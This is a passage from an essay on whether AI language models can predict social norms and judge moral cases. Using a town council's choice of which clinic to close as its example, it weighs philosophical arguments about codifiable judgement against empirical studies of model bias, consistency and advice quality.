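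Living among people also helps someone notice when norms change. Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate norms in 26 societies now and twenty years earlier, and compared the estimated changes with those in two real surveys. Excluding scenarios about headphones, where the change is well known, three of the models did no better than chance at identifying whether a behaviour had become more or less acceptable. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 62% of the time.

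### What people do when someone breaks a norm

A council needs to know whether residents will dislike a decision and what they will do if they dislike it. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) studied such *second-order* expectations, which concern how others will respond when someone breaks a norm. They asked 871 Americans, across 450 everyday violations, what an onlooker would do and what the onlooker should do, depending on how well the onlooker knew the offender.

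People often expected restraint, choosing "do nothing" 22% of the time when the onlooker was family or a close friend, 38% for acquaintances and 60% for strangers. The six models the researchers tested, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted more punishment than people did, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. When the question changed from what onlookers would do to what they should do, the models moved from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The larger commercial models did lean more towards inaction when the onlooker was a stranger.

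An adviser with this bias could predict an outcry where residents would only grumble, and the council might then drop a good plan. Rai and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including training text that contains more outrage than everyday life does and later training that rewards decisive answers.

The human answers in this study are also expectations, not observations of what people did. People often misjudge one another. In *pluralistic ignorance*, for example, most members of a group privately reject a norm but believe that the others support it. Rai and colleagues think their participants may already have overestimated how much others punish, in which case the models overestimated it even more. People who ask AI systems how their neighbours would react could come to believe that their community is harsher than it is, and act on that belief.

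Models can sometimes predict such beliefs about others well. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) asked them to predict how much support Americans think climate policies have. The average error was 3.7 percentage points for Meta's Llama, 8.3 for Claude and 17.0 for GPT, while Gemini gave no predictions. A council could use such predictions alongside an ordinary poll to find out whether residents oppose a plan or only think everyone else does.

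### From what people accept to what is right

An average can hide a conflict, since a rating of 4.5 could mean that everyone is lukewarm or that half the town answered 0 and the other half 9. A council would have to handle those cases very differently. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) tested two ways of getting the whole spread of opinion from a model. Asking it directly what share of a demographic group would give each answer was more accurate in 77% of cases than asking it to play a member of the group twenty times. The simulated people often all gave the same answer, so a council that polled them could have mistaken a divided town for a united one. The model, GPT-4o-mini, was small and is now old, so the size of its errors is weak evidence about current systems.

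Even a perfect prediction of the whole spread of opinion would not settle what the council should do. The prevailing view largely settles questions of manners, because whether wearing headphones at dinner is rude depends mostly on whether people take it as rude. Closing the south clinic is different, since residents might approve of it because they wrongly believe that hardly anyone uses the clinic, or because they don't much care what happens to the elderly.

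Norms also change, as noted in the title of the 90-society survey. If a norm changed between two decades, a model that predicted it perfectly both times would give different answers about the same behaviour with zero error each time, so the score cannot show whether the change was an improvement. Closeness to the average also cannot show that a model judges better than the people who set the standard, and neither can agreement with an expert panel. Someone who objected to a widely accepted injustice would have scored badly. People's ratings of an AI system's moral advice have a similar weakness because they also measure approval.

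Haggstrom's main point is that knowing a norm is different from being inclined to follow it. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who draws a comparison with the examinations of imperial China, which promoted officials who could write convincing essays on Confucian ethics. The essays showed who knew what the examiners wanted to hear, but some of those officials were presumably corrupt.

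Public disapproval can still be evidence that a decision is wrong. If forty residents think a plan is unfair, they may have noticed something the planners missed. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they formed their views independently than if they all read the same article, just as agreement among four independent models is stronger evidence than agreement among four similar ones.

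## Whether judgement can be learned from cases

A council that knew what each closure would do, and how residents would feel about it, would still have to judge which clinic to close. Many philosophers doubt that a machine could take this last step, because they think judging a situation goes beyond recognising patterns in earlier ones. Their usual argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Good judgement is not *codifiable*: no finite set of rules settles every case correctly.
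- A machine can only follow rules that somebody has written down.
- So a machine cannot judge well.

### Why rules run out

The claim about judgement comes from Aristotle, who held that general statements about how to act are true in most cases but not all. Where they fail, people need practical wisdom (*phronesis*). *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* (Groff and Symons) describes this as the power to discern what to do in a particular situation. It differs from good character, which means having the right feelings and wanting to act well. Aristotle thought that young people could have good character but not yet practical wisdom, which takes experience.

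McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, compares judgement to perception. A kind person sees when a situation calls for kindness, but also has to see when respecting one person's right matters more than not upsetting another. Kindness therefore depends on a sense of fairness, and McDowell concludes that all the virtues are one complex sensitivity. He thinks nobody could write it down as a set of rules. However subtle the rules were, applying them mechanically would sometimes seem wrong even to the person who wrote them, without that person having changed their mind.

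The philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further. His particularism is the view that moral reasoning doesn't need principles at all, because a feature that counts in favour of an act in one situation can count against it in another. In one of his examples, recounted in *Jonathan Dancy’s particularism*, returning something you have borrowed is usually right, but it is wrong if you learn that the lender stole it. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, points out that a person can reject codifiability without being a particularist. Rules may still be useful, as long as someone with judgement decides when they apply.

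Dancy's example shows what is wrong with scoring options by a fixed weighted sum, as Samuel's checkers program did. Let *r* be 1 if you return the item and *s* be 1 if the lender stole it. A term *a* × *r* with a positive weight *a* always favours returning it. To get the stolen case right, the formula needs another term:

*a* × *r* − *b* × *r* × *s*, with *b* greater than *a*.

Each such exception needs its own term. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways, and thirty facts would not fully describe a town.

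### The case against machines

The claim about machines comes mainly from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI research in the 1960s and restated his case in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). He argued that researchers were wrong to assume that a system of formal rules could reproduce complex human behaviour, because skilled people rely on know-how that they cannot state. For example, an experienced nurse may see from the doorway that a patient is getting worse but be unable to say which signs showed it.

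Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser combine the two claims in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), which is about weapons that choose their own targets. Most objections to such weapons concern faults that engineers might fix, such as poor target recognition. Purves and his co-authors wanted an objection that would hold for every future system, so they argued that moral judgement cannot be codified. They left open what it requires, but suggested consciousness or practical wisdom, and doubted that a computer could have either.

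They also conceded that machines might make fewer non-moral mistakes than soldiers, both empirical ones, such as taking a farmer for a fighter, and practical ones, such as firing too late. A machine with no moral judgement could therefore still kill fewer people wrongly than soldiers do. Their main reply is that a fighter must also act for the right reasons, which is a claim about motives, not results.

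The same gap weakens the argument when it is applied to civilian decisions. If judgement is not codifiable, every rulebook gets some cases wrong. Every council also makes mistakes, and a rulebook that failed in three cases out of a hundred would outperform a council that failed in ten.

### Systems that learn without a rulebook

The claim about machines fairly described MYCIN, but it doesn't fit systems that learn from cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one such system, Delphi. Its developers gave it 1.75 million human moral judgements, mostly from educated Americans, instead of a list of principles. Delphi could respond to new dilemmas in ways that many people found intuitive.

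Some opponents of rules thought neural networks might explain how people learn right and wrong from cases. These systems learn by adjusting large numbers of connections, and language models are one kind. Graff notes that Dancy was among these opponents. Critics had told him that people could learn from cases only if the cases had something in common that a principle could state, but he rejected that inference in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). The philosopher Paul Churchland argues in *Rules* that people can't be working from a mental rulebook, because no living creature could pick out the relevant rules from so many in the time it has to act. He concludes that people must hold their moral knowledge in some other form, and he thinks neural networks may show what it is.

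A defender of the argument can correctly reply that a finished language model is still a code, since fixed numbers and arithmetic determine its probabilities. But this changes the meaning of "codifiable", and neither the old meaning nor the new one makes both of the argument's premises plausible. McDowell has good reasons for saying that judgement can't be codified in rules that people can write and understand, but a machine doesn't need such rules. If "codifiable" instead covers any finite procedure, machines are certainly limited to codes, but the failure of written rulebooks is not evidence about what billions of learned numbers can do. The human brain might also be a finite physical system, in which case the argument would rule out human judgement too.

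Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that if human sensitivity to situations could be codified, somebody would probably have coded it into machines by now. But their paper is about systems that find patterns in data without anyone writing the patterns down. The failure to code an ability by hand is weak evidence that such a system couldn't learn it.

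### Ambiguity, contingency and the frame problem

Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, makes a version of the argument about politics. He thinks political decisions would get worse if governments handed them to machines, though he doesn't deny that governments could do so. Political questions are *ambiguous*, since people dispute the goals and even what the problem is. The clinic decision might be about saving money, or about why so many old people live far from any other doctor. Political questions are also *contingent*, meaning that it is still not clear what to do after the experts have reported and everyone has argued, yet someone has to decide. According to Innerarity, algorithms need clear yes-or-no categories, work by "if… then" steps and leave out context.

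Innerarity's description of algorithms fits older software much better than language models. A computer stores everything as zeros and ones, but it can use them to represent a probability of 0.63 as easily as a yes. Innerarity replies that such probabilities end up as yes-or-no answers, but a council debate also ends in a yes-or-no decision, because the clinic either closes or stays open. A language model also takes context into account, since each word it produces depends on all the text before it.

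Innerarity also compares a child, who can recognise cats after seeing two pictures, with a machine that needs an enormous number. But the child has already spent years looking at the world. A trained language model can also learn a new category from a few examples.

The argument from contingency is stronger, but it applies to people as much as to machines. If no amount of information can settle a question, someone has to decide without conclusive reasons, but that doesn't by itself show that a person would decide better. Innerarity says that democracy ultimately rests on the people's authorisation, not on the quality of its decisions. That is a reason for the council to keep the decision even if a machine has better judgement.

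He also cites the *frame problem*, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. It began as a problem in logic. A program that reasons from explicit statements must be told what each action changes and what it leaves alone. With 50 possible actions and 200 facts, listing what stays the same could take nearly 10,000 statements, such as "moving the pharmacy does not change the bus timetable". Philosophers later applied the name to the wider problem of how a system can identify what is relevant without checking everything.

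The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem of working out what is relevant with a story about a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery but fails to consider that the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, and the bomb goes off while it is proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They build a third that ignores irrelevant consequences, and it is still listing the ones to ignore when its bomb explodes.

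A language model avoids this problem because it doesn't go through the facts one by one. Training has made some continuations of a text about closing a clinic far more probable than others, so the model mentions bus routes rather than the colour of the walls. It is less clear what happens when texts about clinics rarely mention the important fact.

### The fact that nobody listed

Suppose a planner visits the south clinic with a checklist of patient numbers, ages, travel times and repairs. In the waiting room she notices several people without appointments who live alone and come every Tuesday for the company. When one of them didn't turn up last winter, the others asked a nurse to ring him, and it turned out he had fallen and couldn't get up. The checklist has no line for this, but the clinic is how the town finds out that someone living alone is in trouble, and free taxis to the north clinic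 would not replace that.

Wood and Rebera give the example of a targeting system that correctly identifies an enemy soldier as a lawful target but misses the fact that he is bathing, which might make a human soldier hesitate. They say people can be stopped by something that matters even when they weren't looking for it.

A machine could miss the Tuesday visitors because nobody had written about them, which is the problem of local knowledge again, or because it had read about them and treated them as unimportant. Only the second is a failure of judgement, and researchers could test for it. They could put one sentence about the visitors on page 140 of a long planning file, ask the system for a recommendation, and see whether it mentions them. They could then change the sentence to say that the visitors only come in to wait for a bus, and see whether the system stops giving them much weight.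 Human planners should get the same files, since they might overlook the sentence too.

Machines may already be ahead of people on one part of this task. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025), who is sceptical about AI judgement for other reasons, grants that language models are much better than people at producing long lists of considerations that might be relevant. But a planner given a hundred considerations still has to see which one should change the decision.

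### A learner from outside human life

Graff accepts that neural networks can be more flexible than rulebooks, but he worries about what they learn from their examples, because any finite set of examples fits more than one pattern. He and McDowell both draw on a case from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil told to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008, convinced that this is the same as before. The teacher meant 2*n*, where *n* is the position in the series. The pupil's answers fit a different rule, which is 2*n* up to *n* = 500 and 4*n* − 1000 after that, so the first 500 answers are the same under both rules.

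Graff argues that people seldom diverge like this because they share what Wittgenstein called a *form of life*. They have similar bodies and upbringings, so they have a similar sense of what hurts and which things are alike. A parent who corrects a child also says why the act was wrong, perhaps in a sharp voice, and asks how the child would have felt, while a neural network may get only the label "wrong".

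Graff imagines a care robot looking after a forgetful patient who must not eat gluten. It learns from examples to step in whenever he tries to buy bread. A human carer would know that the point is to prevent harm, but the robot may only have learned to react to things that look like bread. When the shop starts selling gluten-free bread, the robot stops him from buying that too. Image classifiers have made stranger mistakes. One classified a picture of a panda as a gibbon after researchers changed the picture too slightly for people to notice.

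A current language model would probably not make the bread mistake, because the text it learned from explains what gluten does. That text also contains many reasons, comparisons and reproaches, so the model learns from much more than labels. Anyone can now ask a language model to imagine a situation from another person's point of view and get a sensible answer, contrary to Graff's claim that nobody can ask this of a neural network.

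The models' success with American social norms counts against Graff's argument, but their weakness on cultural differences that people rarely write about is what we would expect if he were right.

He concludes that a learning system might do as well as good human judges, or better, but that nobody could know this in advance. With people, we rely on signs such as the reasons they give and their tone. A language model has learned from text to produce the same kinds of reasons, so its reasons are weaker evidence that it has understood.

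If Graff is right, a system with an excellent record should still make bizarre mistakes when circumstances change, for example when a new technology arrives. Correcting one mistake should also do little to prevent similar ones. Graff's view would be weakened if the system were tested on situations that arose only after its training and its mistakes were no more frequent or bizarre than those of experienced people. A good score on familiar cases would not refute the view.

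Wittgenstein's puzzle is primarily about people. McDowell argues that no finite record of behaviour guarantees what a person will do next, any more than it does for a mechanism. The difference between people and mechanisms is one of degree. People have a long record of agreeing with one another in new cases, but they share less with some people than with others. For example, a planner who has always driven may misjudge what a bus journey means to an 85-year-old.

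Graff would allow the use of machines where people can list nearly all the relevant features and state without exceptions how they count. His example is triage after a disaster, where most countries already use checklists or decision trees. He contrasts this with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Between 2004 and 2019 the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly because officials had to rely on checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to judge individual cases. The scandal is good evidence against rigid rules, whoever applies them, but weaker evidence against systems that learn. Unlike in triage, nobody deciding whether to close a clinic can be sure the list of relevant facts is complete.

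### A power and not a habit

Groff and Symons are willing to assume that a machine could learn good habits from a large collection of praiseworthy decisions. It would then have what they call "nice teenager level" morality. It would do well in ordinary situations and badly when principles conflict.

Suppose a hospital trains a system both to respect individual patients and to share resources fairly across the population. When these aims conflict, the system has to determine which matters more in that case. The hospital could also train it on examples of such choices, but Groff and Symons ask what would then settle conflicts between this training and the rest. In another example, someone has promised to water a colleague's geraniums and then gets the chance to see a favourite band in another town. A teenager might insist that promises must be kept, while a wise adult might see that the concert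 matters more.

The regress starts only if ranking principles needs a separate system. A model that learns from whole decisions can learn weights that depend on the situation. Its score for an option could be

*w*(*x*) × respect + *v*(*x*) × fairness,

where *x* is everything in the description of the case, and training sets *w* and *v* together. Nothing else has to choose between the principles. This doesn't show that the weights will be good ones, but it does show that the system need not pick them arbitrarily.

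Older models show some evidence of teenage judgement. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2024 study by Takemoto on whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. Larger models generally agreed with the average human preference, but their preferences were nearly all-or-nothing where people were more divided. If newer systems could match experienced adults on conflicts between principles, including unfamiliar ones, the prediction of teenage judgement would be false.

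Groff and Symons also make a claim that such a result would not refute. They define practical wisdom as a power that no regular pattern of responses, certain or probable, can capture. They also say that someone acting from habit can do the right thing by luck. If a machine decided as well as wise people for twenty years, they could still say that it had reproduced wise decisions without having wisdom. No record of decisions could refute this, but for the same reason their claim gives the town no grounds to expect the machine to decide badly.

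Groff and Symons set a standard that is also hard for people to meet. They say that even adults may fall short of it when busy or distracted, as many people in council meetings probably are. They accept that their argument won't persuade everyone. A utilitarian, for example, measures every option by the well-being it produces and so doesn't need a special ability to rank different kinds of value.

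### Gaps that inference cannot fill

Queloz starts from a reason for optimism about AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that true things are connected in a web that lies don't fit into. If so, a model can learn from incomplete and partly false text, because the truths it has can help it recover missing ones and reject errors.

Queloz illustrates this with a noughts-and-crosses grid that has a single cross, in the middle row of the left column. Suppose someone lists several truths about the grid and then deletes "the cross is not in the right-hand column". A reader can infer the deleted statement from the others. The cross is not in the top or bottom row, so it must be in the middle row, and the list also includes the fact that it is not in the right-hand square of that row.

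Unlike factual truths, truths about values may conflict with one another. Queloz draws on *value pluralism*, the view that there are several distinct values, that they often conflict, and that no common unit or fixed order of priority settles the conflicts. When two beliefs about geography contradict each other, at least one is false. But "the town ought to protect the old" and "the town ought to serve as many people as it can" may both be true even when the town can't do both. If the town rightly closes the south clinic, the elderly users still have a claim on it, and it may owe them an apology or a bus service.

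A model therefore can't work out how much a value matters in one case from how much it mattered in others, as it could with a missing distance on a map. Queloz discusses Kaleido, a system Sorensen and colleagues designed to show conflicts between values. It produces a hundred considerations, removes irrelevant and repeated ones, and gives each of the rest a relevance score from 0 to 1. But it learned these scores from text generated by GPT-4, so they mainly reflect how likely GPT-4 was to mention a value in that kind of situation. If care of the old scored 0.9 and convenience scored 0.7, the council still wouldn't know how much inconvenience it should accept.

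This suggests that more facts and longer reasoning will help AI systems much less with conflicts of value than with mathematics or geography. Researchers could check this by training a model on people's considered judgements about some conflicts, such as privacy against security, and testing it on very different ones, such as loyalty against honesty. If it did about as well on the new conflicts, that would be evidence that values have enough structure for a model to apply what it learned from some conflicts to others. Queloz says only that the task will be harder, and that models may find other ways to go beyond their training.

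People face the same difficulty. A councillor who has settled ten such conflicts can't deduce the answer to the eleventh. But values must have some structure, or children could not use examples to learn which considerations matter. It is unclear how much structure values have, and Queloz doesn't show that people have a better way than AI of dealing with the gaps in it.

Queloz argues instead that the judgement belongs to whoever has to act. An adviser can say which option the relevant considerations favour, but the person must still decide whether to take it. In a choice of career, the answer should also be true to who that person is. This is convincing for careers, but less so for a councillor deciding about clinics, who is supposed to set personal commitments aside. His remark that a decision should sometimes be ours even if it isn't the best one does apply to both cases, and it concerns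 who is entitled to decide.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) treats consistency as a core requirement of moral reasoning and a test for language models. A pluralist can accept this requirement, even though it seems opposed to pluralism, because it rules out only commitments that vary arbitrarily between equivalent situations. If a model recommends closing the south clinic when the file lists that option first, and the north clinic when the order is reversed, it has made a mistake on either view.

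## How AI systems do on moral cases

Researchers have given many moral cases to both language models and people and compared their answers. Most of the cases are about private matters, such as what to tell a spouse, and most published results are for models that newer ones have since surpassed.

### Advice compared with a professional's

The best-known comparison is by Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025). They first asked 501 American adults to rate moral explanations written by other participants or by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. People rated the model's explanations as slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful.

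Their second study compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral problems in "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column. Nine hundred people rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, while their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its higher ratings.

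Another problem is that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of those columns, as Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They avoided this by giving the older GPT-4 twenty letters that the newspaper published after the model's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so it would write in his style. Online participants, business students and a panel of academics and clergy then rated how useful the advice was, from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written it.

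Appiah and GPT-4 received nearly equal average ratings in *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023): 5.05 and 5.06 from online participants, 4.27 and 4.21 from students, and 4.94 and 4.92 from experts. Other raters saw both answers and chose the more useful one. Online participants chose GPT-4's about 60% of the time, experts 55% and students 51%, but only the online participants' preference was statistically significant. The expert panel was so small that its result is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

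### The man with the secret trust fund

In one of the twenty letters, a 44-year-old man says he gets $25,000 a month from a trust fund and has hidden it from his spouse, a doctor, throughout their ten-year marriage. When they met, he said he was a consultant. He has often told his spouse that they don't need to work because his income is secure. His family advises him to keep quiet, but the secret is getting hard to bear.

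GPT-4 wrote that hiding the money from his spouse breached trust. Its reply mentioned that he might have wanted to be loved for himself, but countered that marriage is a legal partnership and that his spouse couldn't make informed decisions about their life together. It encouraged him to tell the truth, and added that his spouse had grown to love him without knowing about the money.

This advice is sensible but doesn't fit the letter very well. GPT-4 wrote that the spouse might have chosen to work less if they had known there was a safety net, although the man had repeatedly told them they didn't need to work. It suggested a motive he hadn't mentioned and didn't address the family advice he cited. It also left out the story about being a consultant, which makes this a lie as well as a secret, and offered almost nothing on how to start the conversation.

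Terwiesch and Meincke print the Appiah reply they used as a model of his style, though not his answer to this letter. That reply concerns a mother and stepfather who planned to disinherit any child who married outside their form of Judaism. Appiah consulted a scholar and learned that in the mainstream tradition even people who abandon the religion keep their right to inherit, so the plan conflicted with the law it was supposed to honour. He also noted that the plan gave the children a reason to put off marrying until their parents died. He thought it came too close to coercion and suggested that the parents discuss it with a rabbi.

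Appiah found a fact that wasn't in the letter and a consequence that the parents had probably not considered. The letters are different, so this is only an illustration, and current models can look up religious law. But Meincke and colleagues noticed something similar when they compared answers to the same letters. In four of the twenty cases, people who read both answers were less likely to choose the AI than people who were only asked which source they would prefer. One case was about beachgoers who arrive early, leave their belongings to hold a spot and go away. In these four cases, Appiah said clearly what to do, while GPT-4 stayed more abstract.

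### What a rating can show

High ratings show that readers find the advice useful or agree with it, which matters if the aim is to get people to take it. But they are evidence that the advice is right only if the raters can tell whether it is. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that they can. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he says that someone reading quickly might reject an answer that Appiah had reached after long thought. The expert panel partly addresses his doubt, but only weakly because the panel was small.

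Ratings also depend on who people think wrote the answer. Meincke and colleagues showed the same pairs of answers to two groups. People chose GPT-4's answer 53.7% of the time when they didn't know the source and 46.8% when they did. *A moral Turing test*, which used GPT-3.5 models, similarly found that people agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who wrote them.

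A model's writing style can raise people's ratings of its moral evaluations. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to GPT-4's writing style.

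Average ratings also favour safe answers. Terwiesch and Meincke compare one piece of advice that scores 5 with two pieces that score 1 and 7. The pair averages 4, but may be more useful to a reader who can ignore the bad advice.

### Picking out what matters

People who write to a columnist have already chosen which facts to include. In a real decision, someone has to notice the relevant facts, as the planner noticed the Tuesday visitors at the south clinic. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested this by splitting moral judgement into five tasks: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighting them, explaining why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and saying what else it would help to know. Members of the public and six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did these tasks. In each of two experiments, almost 600 other people compared pairs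 of answers.

The researchers used the comparisons to estimate a score *β* for each source. The chance that a rater prefers A's answer to B's is

1 / (1 + e^−(*β*(A) − *β*(B))),

and the public's score is set at 0. A model with a score of 0.33 would therefore win about 58% of its comparisons with the public.

The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. All six models did at least as well as the public on every task, and four were significantly better at identifying the relevant features. But the models might have seen these cases in training, and the people who wrote them had already removed most of the irrelevant details.

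The second experiment used 12 unpublished cases that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words that would have signaled which were relevant. Three of the six models were now significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features, and the other three were about as good. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which means it went from winning about 53% of comparisons to about 41%. The models were still about as good as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions.

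The comparison favored the humans, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. A model that lost to these answers might still have done better than a typical person.

The second experiment also included professional philosophers, and raters didn't prefer their answers to the public's on any task. Either philosophers are no better at this or ordinary raters can't tell when they are. The raters also didn't agree with each other very strongly. On average, 73% sided with the majority, compared with about 64% if eight or nine raters had tossed coins.

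Newer evidence suggests that irrelevant details distract models less than they used to. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on both experiments, describes a larger test in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*. His group generated more than 4,000 short cases, kept 1,000 and asked models to list the relevant features of each. They then added distractions, such as irrelevant details or a surrounding chat transcript. The models still listed mostly the same features, although the distractions badly confused one very small model.

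Lazar concludes that noticing what matters in short texts seems basically solved for AI models, but he acknowledges that the test may be too easy. The test also compares each model with itself, so a model that missed the same feature both times would pass. He also says that models beat people, including philosophers, at identifying relevant features, but the published experiment with philosophers doesn't support this, since no model in it was significantly better at this than the public. Even with added noise, a short case is much easier than a planning file of several hundred pages.

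### Testing reasons instead of verdicts

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers that tested language models on ethics. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference such as the majority view. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, and three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. None checked whether the reasons a model gave had led to its verdict.

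Some argue that reasonable people disagree about most hard cases, so matching a reference verdict is a poor test. They would instead ask whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it gives adequate reasons and treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are understandable. Someone still has to decide what counts as acceptable, but researchers can check consistency without settling that.

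MoReBench scores models' reasoning about moral cases against detailed criteria, written by philosophers, for what a good analysis of each case should contain. Lazar says that the best models scored about 60% to 70%, but no people took the test, so there is no human score for comparison. His group therefore had models write criteria themselves, and they scored as high as 89% when their criteria were compared with the philosophers'. Models' scores on the original task also rose when the group removed ambiguities from the philosophers' criteria. This suggests that the low scores were partly due to the test, though the 89% measures only agreement with experts.

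*Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) argues that no benchmark could show that a system is ethical. A benchmark needs correct answers, so anyone who builds one assumes that there are moral facts, but philosophers dispute whether those exist. Many tests also use moral dilemmas, which philosophers designed to have no agreed answer. If researchers use survey responses instead, they measure only what people say they would want. Even if moral facts exist, a finite test would leave out rare situations in which a mistake could be disastrous.

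This is a good objection to a company that advertises its model as ethical because of a test score, but a weaker one to testing for particular faults. A model that reverses its advice because someone relabelled the options is unreliable whether or not there are moral facts. The argument also applies to people, because if nothing could show that a machine judges better than a planner, nothing could show the reverse.

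### Answers that change with the wording

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that older models' answers to moral cases could change when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral preferences of language models could not be relied on.

In *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. In a second study, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, unlike the 490 people tested.

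A model with this habit might say no to "Should the town close the south clinic?" and also to "Should the town keep the south clinic open?" Readers who saw only one answer could find it very convincing. Maier told PsyPost, in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, that people's high ratings of AI advice do not mean it is "actually more sound".

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) asks about each case in two ways to separate a preference for inaction from a preference for an outcome. In one case, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, he is waiting for your word, and the question is whether you would tell him to go ahead. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether you would stop him. Someone who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer yes and then no, and someone who wants the deer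 to live should answer no and then yes. Someone who answers no both times does nothing in either version, although the deer is spared in the first and killed in the second.

The table shows how often eight models gave each pattern of answers across 218 cases. The last row is what coin tosses would produce.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
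| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |
| Coin tosses | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Two of the small models were less consistent than if they had chosen at random. In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model chose inaction both times less often. Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly avoided that bias but often chose action both times, so a model can score low for inaction and still be inconsistent. Lee and colleagues also selected cases likely to expose the problem. In a random sample of their cases, the average rate of choosing inaction both times was about 17% instead of 30%.

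These models are small or old, and no one seems to have published a retest on the strongest models of late 2026. The improvement with size suggests that the strongest models would do better, but it doesn't show by how much.

Choosing inaction both times isn't always a mistake. People who think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, or that the deer is the friend's business, could do so without contradicting themselves. This defence is less convincing for a council. Doing nothing closes the south clinic if the last council scheduled its closure and keeps it open if nobody has scheduled anything, even though the patients' needs are the same in both cases.

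Lazar's group tested a more demanding kind of consistency. The researchers wrote series of seven statements in which one morally important quantity increased, and had models choose between each statement and unrelated ones. If preventing 20 hospital stays is better than preventing 10, a model should choose it at least as often over any given alternative. The best models scored 70% to 80% on keeping the right order, compared with 10% for a model trained only to continue text. They were more coherent on subjects close to those their later training had covered, which is a reason for caution about unfamiliar decisions.

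There is less evidence on whether models' moral views vary less than people's. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of 940 people's ratings of 60 situations with those of two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and one that preceded it. The models' ratings rose and fell with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 situations and covered little of the rating scale. Kilov and colleagues also found that a model gave largely similar answers when asked about the same case five times. Councils that all consulted the same model might therefore share its mistakes.

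### Political cases

Kilov and colleagues deliberately left out cases that raised legal or political questions, so their results offer little evidence about what a council should do. *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics* (Turobov, 2025) describes a test on a real political decision, the UK's Infected Blood Compensation Scheme. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the background, the proposed scheme and the criticism of it, and had to respond as a member of a senior political committee. It recommended rejecting the regulations and sending them back for immediate revision, with timelines, an impact assessment and a budget.

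Turobov considers this answer outside the range of sensible political decisions, because the model focused on procedure and missed the moral and social reasons for acting. The answer resembles the preference for "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. But this was one test of a model that newer ones have far surpassed, no politicians or officials answered the same question, and only Turobov judged the answer unreasonable.

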